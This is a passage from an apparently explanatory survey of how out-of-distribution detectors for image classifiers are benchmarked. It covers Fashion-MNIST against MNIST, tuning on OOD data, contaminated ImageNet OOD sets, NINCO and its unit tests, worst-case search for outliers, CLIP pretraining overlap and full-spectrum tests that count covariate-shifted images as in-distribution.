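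The test can distinguish between ways of training a network. Ahmed and Courville added a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, in the hope that the network would learn more about the shapes of objects. This raised the MSP's average precision to 40.2% and accuracy to 96.8%. They also hid a random square near the centre of each training image. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They take this as a warning that better accuracy can come with worse detection, but the fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the result is better evidence that accuracy can improve without helping detection.

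For a harder version, they divided groups of similar ImageNet classes in the same way, including hounds, snakes, spiders, cars and fungi. With one species of snake held out, the MSP averaged 18.6%, where chance was 11.1%. With one fungus held out, it averaged 42.6%, where chance was 16.7%.

Holding out classes does not remove every irrelevant clue. Ahmed and Courville note that people usually photograph race cars on race tracks and ringneck snakes in their hands, because the snakes are small. A detector might flag the track or the hand instead of the unfamiliar object. They therefore hold out each class in turn, because a single fixed split might favour methods that exploit such habits. Their test covers only new classes, so it does not measure how a detector treats images from a broken camera or an entirely different source.

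### Other pairs, other winners

Fashion-MNIST against MNIST is only one example of how test inputs can differ from training data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs built from seven datasets of colour images. They used the same network design and training recipe throughout, and no OOD data for choosing settings. They tested the MSP, the Mahalanobis distance, ODIN (a variant of the MSP) and their own method, POD, which uses an input's average distance from 20 training examples of each class.

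None of the four methods was best on every pair. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs and a lower one on the other four. Someone who compared the two on a single pair chosen at random would have had a one-in-four chance of finding ODIN better.

Averaging over many pairs may not solve this, because the ranking also changed with the amount of training data. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on a tenth of the images, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on just three pairs. They attribute its decline to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples.

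They give two artificial two-dimensional examples to explain why no method is best in every case. Each has two known classes that both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule can separate perfectly.

- In one example, the OOD points are far from the training data and far from the class boundary. The linear classifier is more confident about all of them than about any ID point, so the MSP has an AUROC of 0. The distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 1.
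- In the other example, the OOD points are close to the boundary, and a few unusual training examples lie near them. The classifier's confidence is lower on the OOD points, so the MSP has an AUROC of 1. The unusual training examples make the OOD points look familiar, and the distance score reaches only 0.325.

These scores differ because of where the OOD points lie, so a better implementation of either method would not remove the differences. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem and that researchers should study more specific versions of it.

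Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test their method, MSMA, on several kinds of images, including clothes and digits. MSMA trains a network to estimate how steeply the log density of the data changes around an image after adding each of ten amounts of noise, which gives ten numbers per image. A simple second model then learns which combinations of these numbers are normal. They tried three kinds of second model, with the same default settings in every test. The last column of the table is for brain scans, with children aged 9 to 11 as ID and six-year-olds as OOD. All figures are AUROCs.

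| Second model | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.826 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.821 | 0.967 | 0.943 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.693 | 0.991 | 0.916 |

The nearest-neighbour version was the best of the three on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and clearly the worst on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. All three versions did better on the brain scans than on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, although a person would find the brain scans far harder to tell apart. Datasets that look very different to people can therefore be harder for a detector to separate than datasets that look similar.

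The brain scans may also contain clues unrelated to age, since the older and younger children's scans came from different research projects. The scans differ visibly in contrast as well as in brain shape. The difference in contrast may come partly from age and partly from differences in scanning, and the AUROC does not separate the two.

Results also vary between networks on the same pair of datasets. Kristiadi and colleagues' network and Meinke and Hein's both used only the MSP, yet their AUROCs on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST were further apart than those of DUQ and the ensemble. A gap between a new detector's result and a published figure for an old one could therefore easily come from different training recipes.

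### Settings chosen with OOD data

Most detectors have settings that researchers must choose. ODIN, for example, divides the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, and changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the network's confidence. If researchers choose the T and ε that best separate the ID images from the OOD test set, they are using information that nobody would have in practice.

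Tajwar and colleagues searched 44 combinations of T and ε and recorded the best one for each pair of ID and OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the best was T = 10 and ε = 0 for SVHN, but T = 1 and ε = 0.005 for the celebrity faces of CelebA. A table that reports the best result for each OOD dataset therefore combines results from several slightly different detectors under one name. With a tenth of the training data, choosing settings separately for each pair increased the number of pairs on which ODIN beat the MSP from 13 to all 16.

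Tuning detectors on OOD data was common practice for some time. According to Mahmood and colleagues, ODIN's published results relied on a search that used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that both ODIN and the Mahalanobis method adjusted the size of the pixel changes for each OOD dataset. The original Mahalanobis method also used OOD examples to set the weight of each network layer.

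On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, Mahmood and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.826 without tuning, compared with 0.994 for a tuned version of Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio. They could not reproduce the 0.994 with Ren and colleagues' released code, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from tuning.

### Tuning on a third dataset

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the weight λ of DUQ's gradient penalty using notMNIST, a dataset of letters in different typefaces, and picked the value that best separated clothes from letters. They avoided tuning on MNIST because, as they point out, anyone who had the OOD images in advance could train a classifier to recognise them. Using notMNIST is better than tuning on the digits, but letters and digits are both simple bright symbols on a dark background, so a λ that suits one may suit the other for reasons that do not apply to, say, photographs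 of food.

Their results also show that notMNIST was of little help in choosing λ. The AUROC on notMNIST was 0.946 for both λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, and it varied by more than 0.01 between training runs. On MNIST, the same two settings gave 0.955 and 0.932. NotMNIST therefore did not really distinguish λ = 0.05 from a setting that did worse on MNIST, although van Amersfoort and colleagues cite λ = 0.05 doing best on both datasets as support for their procedure. They acknowledge that notMNIST is not a reliable substitute for other datasets in general.

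*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* used EMNIST, which extends MNIST with handwritten letters, to choose its detector's settings for Fashion-MNIST. MNIST is hardly an unseen kind of input for a detector tuned this way.

Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test to reduce this problem. It uses three datasets at a time: one as ID, one to choose the threshold and other settings, and one for the final evaluation. They averaged the results over every suitable combination of their datasets, 308 in total, compared with 46 for ordinary pairs. This reduces the influence of a lucky similarity between the second and third datasets.

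Every kind of method tested did worse on OD-test than on ordinary pairs, and the drop was largest for the methods that could adapt most to the tuning data. ODIN did best on larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. On the small grey images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, comparing each image pixel by pixel with the nearest training images worked at least as well as methods that used trained networks. This is further evidence that tests on such images do not require a detector to recognise what a picture shows.

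OD-test reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of these errors may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a score that ranks the images badly. An engineer who sets the threshold from ID data alone would avoid those errors. OD-test also draws its tuning and test images from the same small group of public datasets, some of which resemble each other.

For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ using only ID images, picking the value whose uncertainty best separated the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. This worked well on SVHN, and it can be done for an MRI scanner or a self-driving car, where nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar cases. The procedure assumes that a setting good for finding mistakes is also good for finding unfamiliar inputs. The two tasks often favour different scores, so the assumption may not hold for other methods.

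### Clues from the test procedure

Researchers can also accidentally give a detector information about the OOD data. Many networks use batch normalisation, in which a layer subtracts the average of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. The layer calculates both from the current batch of images during training, but should use fixed values saved from training when it is tested.

If a researcher forgets to switch to the saved values and tests a batch containing only digits, the network's output for each digit depends on all the others. The detector then detects unfamiliar batches, which is much easier than detecting single unfamiliar images. In practice, an unfamiliar image would usually arrive among ordinary ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add that a single image with very different statistics can make its whole batch easy to detect.

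Another mistake is to rescale each dataset by its own mean and standard deviation before giving it to the network. For Fashion-MNIST these are about 0.29 and 0.35, so a black pixel becomes −0.81. For MNIST they are about 0.13 and 0.31, so a black pixel becomes −0.42. A detector could then separate the two datasets perfectly by looking at a black background pixel in the corner of each image. A deployed system could not rescale images this way, because it would need to know that an image was a digit before choosing which values to use. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the Fashion-MNIST values for both datasets and warn that either mistake makes the problem "artificially simple".

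### What a good or bad score supports

A bad score on this pair can refute the claim that a method flags anything unlike its training data. The claim is false if the method accepts most handwritten digits as clothes. Such a failure is also worth investigating because the datasets are so easy to separate. The failure of likelihood on this pair led to a much better understanding of what generative models learn. Ahmed and Courville, who otherwise criticize dataset pairs, accept that they can help diagnose odd behaviour of this kind.

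But a bad score on this test does not mean that a method will miss new kinds of clothing. In *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, Sjögren and Trygg (2021) removed the sandals, sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST and trained a network on the other seven classes. Most of the distance-based scores they tried detected the missing shoes with an AUPR above 0.95, but the same scores reached only 0.61 to 0.73 on MNIST digits. These figures are not exactly comparable, because AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD images in each test, but the digits were clearly not easier to detect.

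A good score shows only that a particular detector, with particular settings, usually ranks these clothes as more familiar than these digits. For example, the rule that checks the edge of the frame should do extremely well on the digits. But if we removed the shoes from the training data, it would still accept every shoe, because Xiao and colleagues prepared the shoes in the same way as the other clothes. It would also accept a blurred coat, or a photograph of a cat shrunk to fill the frame.

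## Do larger image benchmarks fix the problem?

Fashion-MNIST against MNIST is one pair of small greyscale datasets, so researchers have tested on more datasets, with larger photographs and more classes. These newer tests remove some easy clues, but many contain images labelled "OOD" that belong to a class the classifier was trained on.

### From pairs to suites

For years the usual tests took CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID and several other sets of small images as OOD. Later papers moved to ImageNet and several outside collections of photographs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They offer a standard suite instead, which divides the OOD sets into near-OOD and far-OOD:

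| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, with 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Places365 contains scenes, and the iNaturalist images show plants. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet. OpenImage-O and NINCO are varied collections that people checked by hand.

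The suite also standardises the procedure. Some methods train on outside images, and many need OOD examples to choose their settings. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate classes of such images for training, tuning and testing. In the first version, the training classes overlapped with the test classes, so a method could learn to recognise classes it would later have to detect. The new version also leaves out the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet pictures, which contain obvious artefacts. Ahmed and Courville's mixture of three Gaussians separated images of this kind from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

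Tuning remains a weakness. For ImageNet, the tuning images are a held-out part of OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the test sets. The two parts come from the same source, though their classes differ, and this may favour detectors with many settings to tune. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that a detector's performance can vary significantly with the dataset used to tune it.

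### What the suite found

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared 40 methods, and none was consistently best. The table gives average AUROCs for four of them. ASH changes the features before computing a score, mainly by setting small ones to zero.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
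| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the four on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. Methods that change how the network trains did well on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet they generally did no better than post-hoc scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of a winner partly to the inconsistent tests that earlier researchers used to develop their methods. Inconsistent testing may be part of the reason, but Tajwar and colleagues had found similar reversals on small images under a uniform procedure. Consistent tests make the reversals easier to see but don't prevent them, because no single score can suit every OOD distribution.

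Most of the progress on ImageNet has been on far-OOD data. ASH improves on the MSP by 10.5 percentage points there, but by only 2.2 on near-OOD data. The best near-OOD result, 0.822, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image.

For ImageNet, the suite's designers could not sort the OOD sets by meaning, because 1,000 varied classes leave no obvious boundary. They sorted them by how well existing detectors did, so the near-OOD sets are harder by construction. Their difficulty therefore does not show that resemblance to the training data makes OOD data harder to detect. For the CIFAR datasets, the designers sorted the OOD sets by content, and the near-OOD sets are less reliably harder. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the MSP did better on the near-OOD sets (0.803) than on the far-OOD sets (0.778).

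Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring how far apart the datasets are in CLIP's feature space. Three versions of CLIP gave similar orderings of the datasets on most of their measures. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet, so whether a dataset counts as far depends on which dataset it is compared with. These distances still depend on what CLIP learned to distinguish, which may differ from what the classifier under test learned.

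Training on outside images helped mainly when they resembled the test images. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD score from the MSP's 0.803 to 0.883, the highest of any method. Its outside images came from ImageNet, as do the images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. On far-OOD data, outlier exposure scored 0.814, and several methods that used no outside images did better.

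### When OOD images show known classes

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many ordinary things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed any ImageNet class, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| OOD set | Share of images showing an ImageNet class |
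|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels. "Hayfield" is an OOD class in Places, but "hay" is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under ImageNet's "mushroom". Other cases are accidental, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky". The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, another ImageNet class. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that logit scores performed close to chance on striped textures.

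Contamination limits the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose an OOD set has 100 images, of which 60 show a known class. A perfect detector ranks the other 40 below every ID image. It has no reason to treat the 60 differently from ordinary ID images, so each has an even chance of scoring below a random ID image. Its measured AUROC is

$$0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.70$$

If a share c of the OOD set is really ID, a perfect detector's AUROC is at most 1 − c/2. FPR95 also gets worse, because the perfect detector correctly accepts about 57 of the 60 known images and all 57 count as errors.

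Now take a worse detector that fails to recognise known objects in unfamiliar settings, and so gives all 60 images very low scores. On the 40 genuine OOD images it ranks a random ID image higher only 80% of the time. Its measured AUROC is

$$0.4\times0.8+0.6\times1=0.92$$

The test puts it far ahead of the perfect detector, although it is worse on both groups of images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found images in OOD test data that contain objects from ImageNet classes. One shows a pole beside a desert road. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, which the test counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, so its low confidence counted as a success. Another image shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. The transformer confidently predicted "orange", while the ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with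 low confidence.

The flying fox is a more debatable case than the pole. Someone who wants to know the main subject of a photograph would prefer a detector that flags it, since the bat belongs to no known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule suits a classifier that counts as correct if it names any object in view. ImageNet's single label per photograph does not determine which approach is right.

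Removing the contaminated images lowered FPR95 on Species by 25.6 percentage points for the MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between them. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images of known classes.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenOOD v1.5. If its copy of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample, the ceiling on that set is about 0.79. Averaging this with a clean set gives a near-OOD ceiling of about 0.90, so the best result of 0.822 is closer to the maximum than it looks. On the far-OOD sets, ASH scored 0.957, slightly above the ceiling of about 0.945. The contamination rates are estimates, but a detector can exceed the ceiling only by giving unusually low scores to images of known classes.

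### Images checked by hand, and unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid these errors. They chose 64 OOD classes, inspected every candidate image themselves, and kept 5,879. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to remember, so they displayed a network's top five predictions for each image as a reminder. They discarded an image if an object from any of those 1,000 classes was even partly visible, or if they were unsure.

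Deciding what counts as a known class took some research. An ImageNet class has several keywords, and a photograph can belong to the class without fitting all of them. One class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Bornean species. The Sumatran orangutan is a different species but still an orangutan, so it can't be used as OOD in NINCO. The northern elephant seal can be used because it has no external ears and so is not a sea lion.

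Results for each class show failures that an average would hide. The best detector overall used the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer with extra pretraining. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which networks often mistake for bagels. The average over NINCO's 64 classes can't be used to estimate how often a detector will fail in use, because the classes are not a random sample of everything a camera might capture. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that no such sample is possible.

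They also provide 17 unit tests, a term from software engineering for small checks that a working program should always pass. Each consists of 400 simple synthetic images, such as noise or a single colour. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images, and reporting the number of failures separately from the average on photographs.

The table shows the share of images that detectors on two networks accepted as ID. Both networks were pretrained on the larger ImageNet. The colour of the single-colour images varies from image to image.

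| Network and score | Single colour | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance | 2.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ViM on ConvNeXt rejects nearly all single-colour images but accepts every black one. This failure would barely affect the average if black were one of many colours in a larger test, but it could matter a great deal in practice, because a covered lens or a broken camera produces black images. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, although both often do well on photographs. A detector that passes all 17 tests may still fail on photographs of doughnuts, so the photographs and the synthetic images complement each other.

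### New classes without a new appearance

A clean OOD set can still differ from ImageNet in how people took and selected the photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues used in their oracle experiments, to reduce such differences. They took images from the larger ImageNet, which went through the same collection process as the usual 1,000 classes, and removed classes in several steps:

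- They removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
- They removed all living things, because the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels is unreliable for them. It does not record, for example, that cattle are herbivores.
- They removed classes that a network might reasonably treat as part of a known one. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and a cat would then be an unusual example of a known category.
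- They removed classes that look the same as known ones, such as violas, which people can barely tell from violins in a photograph.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Choosing the classes by hand took 20 hours, and a final search for mislabelled images took six. If one person looked at every image in those six hours, they spent less than a second on each, so the check was probably less thorough than NINCO's. The dataset also excludes living things, so it doesn't test detectors on new animals or plants.

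A test with untrained networks suggests that the images in ImageNet-OOD look like ImageNet's. A network with random weights has not learned any distribution, so a detector that uses it should be unable to tell ID from OOD. With five such networks, common scores still flagged blurred images as OOD more often than chance and noisy images less often, because blur and noise change the numbers even a random network produces. On ImageNet-OOD, the scores stayed around chance.

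Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then compared nine scores on 13 trained convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, and on ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

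ASH-B, a version of ASH, beats the MSP by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's gain of 4.3 points on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain of any score on ImageNet-OOD is 0.9 points according to the paper's table, but 0.7 according to its text. Much of the apparent progress on OpenImage-O may therefore come from differences in appearance, though the two datasets also contain different classes.

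The largest logit's small remaining gain over the MSP comes from accepting more of the ID images that the network misclassified, not from detecting new classes better. The two scores rank the OOD images almost identically. Accepting those misclassified images is correct if the task is only to find new classes, but it makes the largest logit worse at catching errors. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified images as ones to flag, the MSP reached 0.869 and the largest logit 0.841.

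### When the OOD class was in the training data

Balachandran's mislabelled memos are an extreme case of contamination. Every "OOD" document was actually ID, so by the formula above even a perfect detector would score only 0.5. The actual score was lower because the memos were near the centre of the data used to fit the detector, which made them look more typical than many other ID documents.

The rest of that July 2026 audit is about recognising such a leak without retraining the network. Balachandran compares two AUROCs computed from the same features. One comes from a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples, and should be close to 1 for a leaked class because the network learned to separate that class from the others. The other is the best AUROC among detectors fitted only to ID data, and should be low because those data include the leaked class. He suspects a leak if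 the linear classifier reaches 0.95 and the best detector stays below 0.65. A new class that is hard to detect will often fail the first condition, as the newsgroup about Mac hardware did.

To test the rule, Balachandran deliberately leaked classes in 20 set-ups and built 32 clean ones. The rule flagged 18 of the 20 leaks and one clean set-up. For each leaked class, he also removed its examples from the detector's fitting data and changed nothing else. The best detector's AUROC rose from between 0.25 and 0.78 to between 0.81 and 1.00. This is good evidence that the fitting data caused the low scores.

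The higher figures are not valid test results, though, because the network had still trained on the classes, and correcting that requires training a new one. Balachandran did this for three other document classes, leaving out one at a time, and his detector scored 0.888 on résumés, 0.891 on forms and 0.818 on scientific papers. The plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.880, 0.914 and 0.862. When the network has not trained on the left-out class, near-OOD detection on these documents works only moderately well, and his more elaborate detector has no clear advantage.

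He then applied the rule to 24 standard tests with image datasets such as CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. It flagged only one, which used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and treated CIFAR-10 as OOD. He considers this a false alarm, because CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover much of the same subject matter as CIFAR-10's broad ones. He therefore found no such leak in these tests, but he did not examine tests on the scale of ImageNet. The rule can also miss leaks. When he applied it to the network's ordinary features, it caught the original memo leak in only two of five runs.

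The rule also doesn't detect the kind of contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. Two of the 24 tests use CIFAR-10 as ID and STL-10 as OOD, one for each of two networks. Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, so if the task is to find new classes, a perfect detector would score about 0.55. The best detectors scored 0.80 in one test and 0.77 in the other, so they were mostly detecting differences between the datasets.

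### Searching for the worst case

All these tests average over a fixed set of images, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a detector accepts one in every 1,000 altered versions of a house number. In a test on 5,000 images, it would make about five errors and get an excellent score. But if we tried 2,000 random alterations of a single house number, we would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that the detector accepts.

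Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search for such images systematically. They define three families of variations. Two have a few adjustable numbers, such as rotation and size in one, and brightness and hue in the other. The third comes from an image generator trained on the OOD set. The search repeatedly makes a small random change. It usually keeps the change if the detector scores the new image as more ID-like, and sometimes keeps it even if not, to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, they take the most ID-like image found.

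The table shows AUROCs for four detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. The last three columns use the worst images that 5,000 separate searches found. CSI combines several scores in a feature space learned without labels.

| Detector | Original images | Moved, rotated or resized | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
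| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The four detectors perform almost equally well on the original images, but very differently under the search. The search turned up generated house numbers that SNGP rated as more in-distribution than all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The Mahalanobis detector tended to accept pink and cyan images, a specific fault that an engineer could investigate. Detectors trained to resist tiny changes to individual pixels were still easy to fool with rotations and shifts.

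The worst-case scores do not estimate performance in ordinary use, because only an attacker would choose the most misleading of 2,000 variations. They also depend on the starting images and the permitted changes. CSI probably does well on moved and recoloured images because it trains with similar alterations. When Yoon and colleagues started from celebrity faces, CSI's score fell to 0.484 on generated images, while outlier exposure still scored 0.736. A single accepted house number disproves a claim that a detector rejects all house numbers, but a failed search does not prove the detector safe, since a longer one might succeed.

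### Are "unseen" classes still unseen?

A test of new classes is easiest to interpret when the network has never encountered them. That was a safe assumption for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but not for models such as CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images with text, according to *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026). *OODBench* argues that definitions based on categories absent from training no longer work for such models, and that even very rare categories may not be new to them.

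A detector can fail to flag an OOD class even if its model saw that class in pretraining. A vision transformer trained to name all the classes in the larger ImageNet labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals "fur seal". Yet the best detector on NINCO, which used a transformer pretrained on the same collection, accepted nearly all of them as ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found no substantial difference between how much this pretraining helped with OOD classes it had included and how much it helped with others. Li and colleagues' concern that pretrained models had already seen the classes in ImageNet-OOD is still reasonable, but on NINCO such overlap does not seem to explain why pretraining improves detection.

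The kind of pretraining matters too. In OpenOOD v1.5, a linear classifier on DINOv2's features beat an ordinary vision transformer on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. CLIP without further training was clearly better only on far-OOD data. On NINCO, it did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although it did well on the unit tests.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that CLIP's representation of a class name is generally a poor stand-in for images of that class. The paper proposes a method that learns better stand-ins from unlabelled test images as they arrive, and reports the best results so far on standard benchmarks. A detector that learns this way may behave differently if the mix of ID and OOD images changes, so its score depends on the particular stream of test images as well as on the method.

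*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses small differences that a whole-image score tends to miss. For example, a bucket may look much like a basket but have a different surface. The method uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, then finds those parts in the image and checks their appearance and arrangement. On CUB, a fine-grained test of bird species, it cut the rate of wrongly accepted OOD images by about 55%. This suggests that some near-OOD failures come from how a detector uses CLIP, not from a lack of information in CLIP itself.

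The test sets have changed less than the models. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates its CLIP detector mainly on ImageNet against iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures. Unless researchers use cleaned versions of Places365 and Textures, a model will score lower for recognising more of the objects from ImageNet classes that appear in those images.

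*What Remains OOD?* (October 2026) instead looks for concepts that are still unfamiliar to web-trained models. It gathers pictures of them through web search and image generation, and reports widespread difficulty among 37 vision-language models and variants. This is evidence that some concepts remain unfamiliar even after web-scale training. But a detector only has to flag a concept as unfamiliar, so a model's failure to recognise the concept does not show that a detector would miss it.

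Whether overlap with pretraining spoils a test depends on what the user wants. Miyai and colleagues' definition depends only on the classes the user names, so knowing the other classes is a legitimate advantage. But a good score on classes that were probably in a system's training data is weak evidence that it will notice things nobody anticipated. *OODBench* proposes asking whether training gave the model an adequate grasp of a concept, not whether the concept appeared at all. By that standard, a fixed set of "unseen" classes can't be equally unseen for every model in a comparison.

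## Should inputs with covariate shift be flagged?

A classifier that has learned to recognise cats from clear photographs should ideally also recognise a blurred photograph or a drawing of a cat. Many detectors would flag both images, because the images' features differ from those of the training photographs or because the classifier is less confident about them. If the system then withholds the answer "cat", the user doesn't benefit from the classifier's ability to handle blur.

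### Reasons to accept them

Ahmed and Courville hold that the task determines which differences matter, so for them blur is irrelevant as long as the cat is still recognisable. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what users want. When a model receives noisy images, scans from a different hospital, or typed digits after training on handwritten ones, people would often prefer a correct answer to a warning.

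They also give a technical reason, which is that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to changes of this kind. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so if the cat moves to the left, the pattern of responses mostly moves with it. Training on altered copies of each image also helps make predictions stable. The better these techniques work, the less the predictions change when an image's appearance does. A detector that uses the predictions to find covariate shift therefore depends on a sensitivity that designers are trying to remove.

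This is a good argument against using the classifier's own confidence to find blurred images, but not against finding them by other means. A separate measure of image quality could detect the blur without requiring the classifier to be sensitive to it.

### Reasons to flag them

A classifier that can handle blur may still make more mistakes on blurred images than on sharp ones. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness example, the network became less accurate but still classified most of the images correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

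Suppose the system can either answer or refer an image to a person who always gets it right. Let a be the probability that the system's answer is correct. Referring the image is cheaper on average if

$$(1-a)\,C_{\text{error}}>C_{\text{referral}}$$

where the two C's are the costs of a wrong answer and of a referral. If a is 95%, a wrong answer has to cost more than 20 times as much as a referral. If blur reduces a to 80%, five times is enough. An app that sorts holiday photographs should probably answer in both cases. A hospital might reasonably refer every blurred scan, even though the model would read most of them correctly.

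The hospital may also not know a. Accuracy on scans from one machine can differ from accuracy on scans from another, and measuring it takes labelled scans from the new machine. Until someone has collected these, flagging is the cautious choice. Flags can also be useful when every answer is right, since a sudden run of them may be a sign that a scanner is failing, before its images become unreadable.

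### The full-spectrum test

Many benchmarks leave out covariate-shifted images of known classes or treat them as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count them as ID instead. A detector should accept these images along with the ordinary ID images, and flag both near-OOD and far-OOD images. They built three tests:

| Test | Training images | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
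|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST | SVHN; USPS, another set of digits | notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10; ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Textures, Tiny ImageNet |

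SVHN is a standard OOD set for CIFAR-10, but here its house numbers are ID because they show the digits the network learned from MNIST.

The MSP performed much worse when shifted digits counted as ID along with the MNIST digits. On this full-spectrum test, its AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.325 against notMNIST and from 0.994 to 0.397 against Fashion-MNIST.

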